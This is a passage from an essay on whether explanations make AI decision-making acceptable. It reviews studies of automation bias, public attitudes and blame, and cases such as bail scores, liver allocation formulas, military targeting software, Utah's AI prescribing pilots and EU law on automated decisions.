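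Physicians' final answers depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the model's answer. When physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they switched to the right answer in 76.9 per cent of cases if they thought the citation supported it, and in 34 per cent if they didn't. When physicians were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer in 34.8 per cent of cases if they thought the citation supported the model's answer, and in 92 per cent if they didn't.

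Whether this is a good bargain depends on the system. Suppose a physician and a system disagree and one of them is right. Let *q* be the chance that it is the system. On these figures, the physician's chance of ending up right is

0.769*q* + 0.348(1 − *q*) with a citation that seems supportive

0.340*q* + 0.920(1 − *q*) without one

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.57. In the experiment the system was right in about 78 per cent of such disagreements, so following the citations improved accuracy. If a system were right in only 30 per cent of them, a convincing citation would cut the physician's chance of being right from about 75 to 47 per cent.

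This calculation assumes that the citations caused the difference, which the study can't establish. Physicians decided what counted as support, and those already partly persuaded may have been more likely to see it. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Still, the calculation suggests that supporting evidence helps least when the overseer knows better than the machine, which is when we most want her to object.

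Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those offered error-free suggestions. All the physicians had been trained, so the trial can't show how much the training helped.

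A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings instead. Half of the 72 physicians saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other AI models had rated its advice. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light indicated when to be suspicious of the advice, but not how the chatbot had reached it.

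### Judges and soldiers

Automation bias is not universal. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Judges in a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but they may have agreed with them anyway. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient to young defendants rated high risk and used the scores less over time.

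The Virginia judges may have been correcting the system or ignoring good advice. They may also have thought that young people deserve less punishment whatever their risk, which is not a disagreement about the forecast. These studies either varied whether judges saw a score or tracked what happened when scores were introduced, so they do not show what an explanation would have added.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) ran a more direct test for the military, using a replica of the interface of a real system that advises on military targets and 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports that the study found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and not the automation bias that many people fear. One of the researchers writes for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that people approved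 strikes more readily when the intelligence came from a human officer than when it came from the system. The same researcher complains that people often make claims about automation bias in targeting without evidence.

Adding explanations reduced the aversion. This was an improvement if the recommendations were sound and the aversion was merely a prejudice, but if they were bad, the officers' suspicion would have helped protect the people targeted by the strikes. An experiment that measures only willingness to approve strikes can't distinguish between these cases.

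Another experiment compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries on an imaginary target-identification task. According to Defense One (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely to trust the AI when it was wrong, and they scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. West Point had made AI a special focus that year. Perhaps general education about how AI fails protects people better than an explanation of each output, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

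### What this means for human control

Explanations are supposed to supply the knowledge that meaningful human control requires. These experiments suggest that they often don't supply it in a form people use, and that reading them can take time the overseer doesn't have. An army or a court therefore can't show that a person is in control by pointing to an explanation on her screen. It would have to test her and the system together on cases with planted errors and count how many errors she catches.

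A defender of explanations could object that the experiments were short. Nobody in them worked with a system for years, as Wood's soldiers do when they learn to predict a system the way a handler learns to predict an animal. In the mammogram study, long experience of the task gave some protection. But in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians agreed with a system's explained predictions 86 per cent of the time on average, even when it was wrong, and the more experienced ones complied more. The study had only ten clinicians, so the link with experience could easily be chance.

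The most useful measures in these trials were simple and would work even with an opaque system. People caught more errors when they were warned that a case was unusual or that the advice was doubtful, and writing down their own estimate first may also have helped. A judge, for example, could record her view of a defendant before seeing his score, and the software could warn her if he was unlike the people in its data.

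Explanations look more valuable before a system is used than during the review of its decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can do, but that person need not review individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues understood their price model well enough to predict its worst mistake. If an engineer had done the same for the drone that killed the farmer, the commander could have kept it away from farmland in the irrigation season. Understanding a system in advance gives people real control over its use but doesn't ensure that anyone checks each decision, so it supports careful delegation rather than a human in the loop.

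### Whether people would let an explained machine decide

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found across nine studies that many people dislike machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well, and it was associated with the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Restricting the machine to giving advice, or describing it as more expert or more capable of feeling, showed some promise in reducing the aversion, but they found it difficult to eliminate.

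If people object because a machine has no feelings, explaining its computation should make little difference to them. But these studies didn't separate the machine's lack of a mind from its opacity. Later researchers asked about interpretability directly. *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants liked interpretable systems at every level of accuracy and autonomy, and thought interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when interpretability reduced accuracy, they preferred accuracy, especially in those same high-stakes cases.

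Most participants seem to have treated interpretability as one good among others. This is a problem for the view that the public believes explanation is strictly necessary. Someone who thought it wrong to jail a man without an explanation, however good the forecast, should be unwilling to give up the explanation for a few more correct forecasts.

People may want explanations more in some areas than others. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making*, held two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who heard evidence over five days. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For recruiting staff and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme, they thought explanations were at least as important. This fits the idea that a patient mainly wants to get well, while a rejected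 applicant wants to know what to dispute. The kidney result fits less well, because allocating a scarce organ also means turning somebody down. The jurors may still have preferred accuracy there because they were thinking of the patient who gets the kidney.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people judged proceedings before an AI judge to be less fair than proceedings before a human one. Giving the parties a hearing narrowed the gap, and so did making the decision easier to interpret. Part of the gap came from people's beliefs about how accurate the judge would be and how thoroughly it would consider the case. That part is a worry about unreliability, which a good record could relieve. A hearing and a clear decision would presumably make a human judge seem fairer too, so the experiments don't show that people would judge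 a human and an AI equally fair if both offered them.

Surveys about weapons have focused more on effectiveness and error than on explanation. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depended a good deal on context, such as whether the weapons would protect American troops. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024) compared concerns about accidents, responsibility and dignity. It found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they thought autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones, and it found limited evidence that concern about dignity drove opposition.

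The reasons people give when asked directly differ from those the experiment suggests. In an Ipsos poll across 28 countries, conducted around the end of 2020 for the campaign against autonomous weapons, 61 per cent of adults opposed the weapons. Two thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half said the weapons would be unaccountable. The poll and the experiment may disagree because people often don't know what would change their minds. Or an experiment about error rates may not move people who hold the dignity objection, and the measured shift may come from everyone else.

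A survey in *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems should reason as their users would, comes closest to the full-explanation test. It asked 150 Americans to choose between three imaginary systems of equal accuracy, or to say that they had no preference. One system could not explain how it reached its decisions. Another explained itself accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third also explained itself accurately, and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would.

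Given two explained systems, a clear majority of people preferred the one that reasoned like a human for advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocations, bail and military targeting. Many did not mind which system they had for predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. The preference in the graver cases suggests that opacity was not people's only concern, since both systems were explained. When participants ranked systems for allocating kidneys and driving cars, they put humanlike reasoning first, even if nobody could adjust it, ahead of an explained and adjustable system that reasoned differently.

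These people seem to want a machine to act on reasons they recognise, and an accurate explanation alone would not satisfy them. Weizenbaum similarly complained that computers decide on bases no human being should accept, but the participants would apparently accept a machine whose bases were human enough. Keswani and colleagues also cite research in which both members of the public and military medical experts were more willing to delegate triage decisions to AI systems that they thought decided as they would.

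The survey has obvious weaknesses. It describes the humanlike system in flattering terms, and few people would turn down thoughtful, informed reasoning for something foreign. Participants may also have doubted that a system with alien reasoning would stay accurate in unusual cases, despite the survey's description. Most importantly, they could choose only between machines. Anyone who thought no machine should grant bail had to pick the least bad one or decline to choose. The results therefore show what sort of machine people would prefer, but not how many would rather have a judge.

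### Who gets the blame

Explanations might also change whom people blame when a system does harm. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* warned that they could shift blame from developers to the system. Its reasoning was that people blame someone for acting on bad reasons, so they may also blame a machine that seems to give reasons. The paper also suggested that explanations could make the people affected seem in control of the outcome, and therefore partly to blame for it.

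Three of the four people who made this argument, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, then tested part of it in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system rejects. The system either gives no explanation, says that Taylor lacks experience, or says that it rejected her because she is a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

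The explanation about experience made no significant difference to anyone's share of blame. The sexist explanation made people blame the developer and the company more, but not the system. So explanation by itself didn't shift blame onto the machine or help people find a responsible human, and people reacted instead to the bad reason that the sexist explanation revealed.

In the second study, Taylor goes to a hospital emergency room with symptoms of a heart attack, and an AI system classifies her as non-critical. Some of the 406 participants were told that she later sees a doctor and gets medicine, and others that she dies. Again, a sexist explanation increased the blame on the developer most. Her death increased the blame on the hospital most. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since developers build the system and its explanations, while a hospital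 decides whether to use it on patients.

This fits how an explanation would affect the farmer's family. They would not automatically shift blame to the engineers if they learned that the drone fired because of an irrigation pipe, but they probably would if it fired because of a factor its makers should never have let it use. But prejudice in real systems is seldom as obvious as it was in the one that rejected Taylor. The hiring system in April's case relied on her college and zip code, and many people would not recognise those as bad reasons without help.

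How much participants blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Many thought it didn't, because people had programmed it. Others blamed the machine about as much as they blamed the humans, so they evidently did not accept the philosophical argument that a machine can't be responsible.

Blaming an AI system for harm can cost the victim compensation if a court then tells jurors to leave the system out when they assign fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans cases in which generative AI had caused harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36 per cent assigned some of the fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again between the victim, the AI's user and the company that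 deployed it. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the relevant judgements, depending on the method of calculation. In some US states, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets no compensation.

Nguyen and colleagues did not vary whether the system was explained. It seems possible that jurors who knew exactly what the company had built would shift less of the blame to the victim, and an experiment could easily test this. Giving a system more autonomy probably makes the problem worse, because the public may then put more of the blame on the system, which can't answer for what it did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro (2026) found that people saw the AI as the greater cause of a harm when it chose the means, or both the goal and the means, and the human as the greater cause when the human chose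 both. People also saw the developer as an important cause, which reduced how much they attributed to the user but not to the AI.

### What opinion can settle

So far, opacity seems to explain only part of the public's resistance to AI making grave decisions. Explanations reduced soldiers' aversion and made AI judges seem fairer. But people gave up interpretability for accuracy when they had to choose, and when they had both, they still cared what kind of reasons the machine used. Good explanations therefore probably wouldn't end opposition to AI in courts. These experiments measure people's reactions, which don't determine who is really culpable or whether it is permissible for a machine to jail someone.

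Public opinion matters more directly to arguments about authority. Lazar holds that power needs authorisation from the people subject to it, and a survey of paid volunteers does not provide that. A citizens' jury is somewhat better, because its members hear evidence and argue before they vote, but it cannot bind other people unless a legislature gives it that power. It can still tell the legislature which explanations citizens would want after thinking about the question for a week.

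Sparrow's argument from convention depends on opinion more than any other objection to autonomous weapons does, because his evidence for a shared understanding that such weapons are disrespectful is people's revulsion. Researchers could test whether an explanation would change that understanding by writing four versions of the killing of the conscript in the river, with either a soldier or a drone as the killer, and with or without a full explanation. They would then ask participants whether the killing showed the conscript respect. Every version would have to stress that the drone was as accurate as the soldier, and the researchers would have to check that participants believed it.

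Most of the people in these studies were Americans who are unlikely ever to be a drone's target, and the officers in *Black Box Warfare* were deciding whether to approve strikes on others. An understanding about respect between enemies has to include both sides, so people who might be in the conscript's position, or who live and farm under the drones, would give better evidence of whether an explanation makes any difference to the insult.

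## Decision rules in use: transparent ones rejected, opaque ones accepted

Most participants in these experiments judged hypothetical machines. Armies, courts and hospitals have used real decision rules for decades, some of them simple enough for anyone to read. In several prominent cases, people resisted the readable rules and accepted the unreadable ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if opacity were the main objection to delegation.

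### A weapon anyone can understand

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls its tripwire, a rule that needs no further explanation. It is also an extreme case of delegation, since the soldier who buries it never sees the victim.

In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines, and its preamble gives their reasons. Mines were killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians. They remained dangerous for years after being laid, which hindered reconstruction and kept refugees from going home. The preamble also cites the rules of war that forbid unnecessary suffering and require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. Nobody complained that mines were hard to understand. If anything, understanding them strengthened the case for a ban, because the trigger that a soldier sets off can also be set off by a child.

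The Mine Ban Treaty covers only devices that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, so an army may keep a similar charge if a soldier fires it by remote control. The drafters may have believed that only people should decide to kill, or they may have wanted a soldier there only to prevent mistakes, since a soldier can see who is coming. Nobody had a mine that could reliably spare civilians, so we can't tell from the treaty whether they would have banned that too.

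Some states have since changed their minds about the ban, although they understand mines no better or worse than before. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Their governments seem to have decided that a grave enough danger could outweigh the risk to civilians.

### A bail score anyone can add up

Judges in New Jersey and many other parts of the United States receive a score called the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, though they are free to ignore it. Advancing Pretrial, the organisation that promotes the score, explains in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) that the score uses nine facts to predict whether a defendant will miss court, whether the police will arrest him again, and whether they will arrest him for a violent crime. According to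 the organisation's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), researchers built the score from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested it on another 500,000.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which paid for this work, published every weight in its *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). To predict missed court dates, the assessment gives a defendant one point for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, and one for a missed hearing more than two years ago. It adds two points for one missed hearing in the past two years, or four for more than one. If the man in the bail case has an earlier conviction and two recent missed hearings, he has five points, which the published table converts to a 5 on a six-point scale. If he can prove that he attended one of those hearings, he drops to three points and a score of 4.

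Supporters of transparency ask for this kind of tool. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments*, a paper from the association of US pretrial services agencies, recommends transparent, not-for-profit and locally tested tools, and contrasts them with COMPAS, a commercial score whose owner keeps the formula secret.

Civil rights groups opposed pretrial risk scores anyway, and in 2018 more than 100 organisations signed a joint statement saying that courts should not use them. The Public Safety Assessment ignores race, but it counts convictions and missed hearings, and Black Americans are more likely to have a criminal record, partly because of where the police patrol. The signatories did ask that any court that insisted on using a score at least make it transparent. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted such tools for years, withdrew its support because it had come to believe that they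 perpetuated racial inequity.

Some objections would apply even to a score with no racial disparity. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues use pretrial detention as a comparison and ask whether it can be right to take away someone's freedom because of what he might do, especially on a prediction barely more accurate than a coin flip. That slightly understates this score's accuracy. In a study of Kentucky defendants, researchers paired someone who missed court with someone who didn't, and the score gave the higher risk to the person who missed court about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Critics also worry that scores can make judging a rote exercise, according to Fox Business' *Judging by algorithm*.

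The field evidence partly supports both sides. In New Jersey, which adopted the score in 2017 and almost abolished cash bail at the same time, the pretrial jail population at the end of 2018 was more than 40 per cent lower than three years earlier. Black people still made up about 54 per cent of the state's jail population, the same share as in 2012. New Jersey changed too much at once for anyone to attribute these results to the score alone. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, isolated the score's effect by showing it to judges in only some cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that it had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on racial disparities. Using data from the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later estimated that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges made.

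So this score would probably fail the full-explanation test's requirement that the system be as accurate as the person it replaces. Someone who rejects it may be objecting to its errors rather than to delegation. People also judge it against different alternatives, and it can look humane next to a system that jails defendants for being poor but harsh next to one that releases nearly everybody. In 2020 California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. Civil rights groups campaigned against it, but so did the bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, so the vote may not show what voters thought of transparent formulas. Critics of the Public Safety Assessment did already have a complete explanation of it, and they used that explanation to make their case.

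### The sickest patient first

Another short formula, with higher stakes, has met much less resistance. Since 2002 the United States has ranked adults waiting for a liver mainly by their score on the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which estimates how likely they are to die within three months. The original formula was

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

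where ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. For a patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 2, the score is

3.78(1.386) + 11.2(0.693) + 9.57(0.693) + 6.43 = 5.24 + 7.76 + 6.63 + 6.43 ≈ 26

Anyone with the blood results can check this. If the patient's creatinine doubled, she would gain 6.6 points and move ahead of many others.

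The formula had a flaw, and because it was public, researchers could find it. Women tend to have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. Women were also more likely than men to die waiting for a liver. Since July 2023 the United States has used MELD 3.0, which adds blood sodium and albumin and gives women an extra 1.33 points. With a sodium of 137 and an albumin of 3.5, the patient in the example would still score 26 if male, but 28 if female.

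Doctors who think a score understates how urgently a patient needs a liver can also ask a national review board for an exception, as UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* explains. This matters most for patients such as those with liver cancer, who may be in great danger while their blood tests look fairly good. And the transplant team can turn down the liver it is offered.

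People have argued about MELD, particularly about how far a liver should travel, but few want to go back to the old system, which relied more on waiting time and on doctors' impressions of symptoms. MELD and bail scores are both published sums with a handful of terms, but MELD might be easier to accept for several reasons. It predicts better. In an early study of the waiting list, when researchers compared a patient who died within three months with one who survived, the patient who died had the higher score about 83 per cent of the time. Death is also a more objective outcome than arrest, which depends partly on the police. Finally, when there are too few livers, somebody has to go without, whereas releasing one defendant doesn't prevent a court from releasing another.

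### Britain's liver score

In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced a more ambitious system in the United Kingdom. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that each liver is offered to the patient on a national list who is likely to benefit most. The aim was to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in an earlier simulation, this approach had gained more years of life than ranking patients by need or by likely survival after a transplant.

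The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It predicts how long the patient would live with the liver and without it, and subtracts the second figure from the first. The developers had good data for only five years after a transplant, so the score doesn't count any survival beyond that.

Suppose a woman of 30 would live two years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a man of 65 would live six months without one and eight years with one. She would gain 28 years and he would gain seven and a half, but the score counts only three years of her gain and four and a half of his, so he gets the liver.

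Real patients show the same pattern. When researchers ran the score on 1,808 people assessed in Edinburgh, it predicted that over five years (1,826 days), the typical patient aged 60 or over would live 263 days without a transplant, compared with 861 for patients aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, both groups would live nearly 1,600 days. The median benefit was therefore almost twice as large for the older group, although the two groups were equally ill by other measures. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

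It is hard to say whether this score counts as transparent. Its makers published it, and experts can read the statistical models it consists of. But Narayanan and colleagues call it more of a black box than the formula it replaced, because neither doctors nor patients can work through it in their heads. They cite a Financial Times investigation that described the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She learned of the score by accident and found that her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain it, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a surgeon's online calculator and, by trying different values, saw how much her age counted against her.

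The calculator largely resolved Meredith's complaint about opacity, but it also gave her a better complaint, that the rule was unfair to the young. A patient group had made the same point through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It objected to the five-year limit because it understood it. Once Meredith understood her score, she still had no way to act on that understanding, since her doctors could not override the score and she could not appeal.

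Reading the models was not enough to find every fault. The score predicted that a patient would live longer without a transplant if she had liver cancer than if she didn't, and for most of its first three years it rarely led to liver offers for people with cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, so this fault appeared only when someone ran both models on the same patients. The health service revised the score in 2022. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) argued for transparent algorithms that patients and clinicians can readily understand.

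The scheme also has achievements. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not get worse. One reader of Narayanan and colleagues' essay objected that the old British formula was a statistical rule too, and that some rule is inevitable when livers are scarce. Both points are true, but they don't justify counting only five years of survival.

In 2025 a review committee recommended changes, which were welcomed by PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. In *NLOS*, the charity backs a simpler score, an end to the unadjusted use of age, a public calculator and an immediate right of appeal. It considers the calculator necessary for appeals because patients can't dispute a number they can't see. It also wants to keep the exception that sends some livers to hospitals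 rather than to named patients, because doctors there have been able to help people the score disadvantages. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* announced in December 2025 that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin.

### Software that suggests whom to kill

Armies say little about the software they use to choose targets, so most of what the public knows comes from official boasts and leaks. *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, cites a claim by US Central Command that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, a pace the command credited to AI-assisted systems. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but because many officers work at once, outsiders can't infer how long anyone spent on each target. They also don't know which decisions the software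 influenced.

In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza. The officers said that it rated how likely people were to be militants, using clues such as frequent changes of phone, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

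If the officers' account is right, their commanders accepted an opaque system because of its measured accuracy. This resembles Alex John London's argument for relying on tested accuracy in medicine, but the accuracy was poor for a system that helps to kill people. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer also said that the people who trained the system had used the word "operative" loosely, so even those counted as correctly marked may have included people whom the law of war protects.

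Responsible Statecraft argues that such systems are so dangerous because they are opaque, so an officer who approves a target cannot inspect the reasons for it. That is a serious problem for an investigation after a strike, but an officer with 20 seconds to decide could hardly use an explanation. Some of the most disturbing parts of the account also involve no opacity. The army reportedly allowed officers to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior militant, a rule that people chose and anyone can understand. The same is true of the American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, which, according to Responsible Statecraft, sometimes targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town.

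Armies have accepted these systems in the sense that they use them. No one asked the people on the lists, and many governments and campaigners want a treaty to restrict such weapons.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

Patients and regulators have been more willing to accept opaque systems in medicine. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which uses photographs of a diabetic patient's retina to decide whether she should see an eye specialist, without requiring a specialist to look at the photographs. In the 900-patient study behind the authorisation, it caught 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild eye disease and correctly cleared 89.5 per cent of the rest. Patients can't inspect the neural networks it partly relies on, but an eye doctor can check its answer by examining the same eye.

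Utah has gone further and let AI prescribe. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there of an app that scans an adult's face, asks about their medical history and prescribes an acne treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from approved treatment plans and does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills.

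The human review gets lighter as the pilot goes on. The company's plan, as described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), has three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
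- After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or one that the system has referred to a doctor.

ASCO AI in Oncology gives slightly different details, with one physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

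None of these conditions requires anyone to explain how the system assesses a face. Utah is relying on the system's record, which will be short. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 patients without a serious adverse event would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 per cent, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent. That may be enough for a low-risk treatment such as a skin cream. Automation bias also makes agreement with physicians a weaker test than it looks.

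Doctors objected to an earlier Utah pilot. In January 2026 the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live and that each renewal calls for clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The board did not mention in its letter that the system was opaque.

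The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal, that the AI had to refer complicated cases to a doctor, and that patients could ask for a human review at any time. It also reminded the board that the board's role was advisory. About three months into the pilot, a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

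Other critics have similar complaints. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. A commentary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that the state gave a machine an authority that people must earn through years of training, examinations and a licence. The legal basis is also unusual. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own rules against AI prescribing and that the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

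An explanation of each renewal would help with one of these complaints, since a doctor could see whether the system had considered side effects. It would not give the board the consultation it wanted or the machine a licence. Doctors also have a financial interest in who may prescribe, which could explain some of their resistance.

### Why some rules are easier to accept

Part of the pattern arises because people can object only to rules they know about. Civil rights groups could attack the bail score's use of past convictions because the foundation had published it, and Meredith could not object to the liver score until she found it by chance. A secret rule may go unchallenged for years, so public silence about an opaque system is poor evidence that people accept it.

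The two liver scores are the fairest comparison, because both are published and ration the same organ, and a low score on either can mean death. The British score is harder to understand, which might account for some of the anger. But it also leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain, and patients could not appeal it, while American doctors could ask for exceptions. Meredith's experience suggests that understanding the score would not have satisfied patients as long as the age problem remained and they could not challenge their scores.

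The harm a mistake does, and whether anyone can undo it, seem to matter at least as much as transparency. A patient prescribed the wrong acne cream can stop using it and message a doctor. A man wrongly jailed may be released after a hearing, though he can't get back the time he lost. Nobody can undo a death caused by a landmine, even if they can explain exactly why it detonated.

It also matters who chose the rule and whether the people subject to it had any say. Nolla's patients download the app and consent. Patients waiting for a liver don't choose the formula, but doctors and patient groups can press for changes and have won some. Utah's doctors were angry partly because officials had gone ahead without the board. Farmers who live near a minefield and people Lavender flags because of their phones have no say.

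These cases are better evidence that transparency is insufficient than that it is unnecessary. Anyone could learn how the mine and the bail score made decisions, and many people still rejected them. But none of the opaque systems here made grave decisions with the agreement of the people they decided about. The patients who accept an opaque system are mostly getting a cream or an eye test, and they can refuse, unlike the people on a target list.

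Britain's new liver scheme could have helped separate these causes. If the health service introduced the public calculator first and changed nothing else for a few years, we could see how many of the complaints had been about opacity. But younger patients would go on waiting longer in the meantime, so the health service has good reason to fix everything at once.

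## Law: where rules demand an explanation and where they demand a person

Some laws entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision, and others require a person to make the decision or to be able to change it. Few of them let a machine decide as long as somebody can explain what it did, which suggests that opacity is not lawmakers' only worry.

### Rules that require an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains both kinds of rule. Under Article 15, a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant explaining the individual decision or only describing the software in general terms.

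The EU's Court of Justice settled most of that dispute in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated check rated the customer a poor credit risk. The Court held that the agency must explain, in terms the customer can follow, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Saying how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not. If the agency claims that the material contains trade secrets, a regulator or court reviews it and decides how much the customer can see.

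The Court reasoned that people need an explanation to contest a decision, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument for a moral right to explanation. But the kind of explanation the Court would accept can leave out what someone needs to dispute, such as the bribe in April's case.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers high-risk uses such as credit scoring, welfare benefits and parts of criminal justice, and the institution that used the system must provide the explanation. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it would not entitle the farmer's family to an explanation.

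Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so although Article 86 itself was not postponed, it is doubtful how much anyone can claim under it before then.

### Rules that require a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article has no exception for systems that people understand. It covers an automated refusal whether the system uses a short published formula or a neural network.

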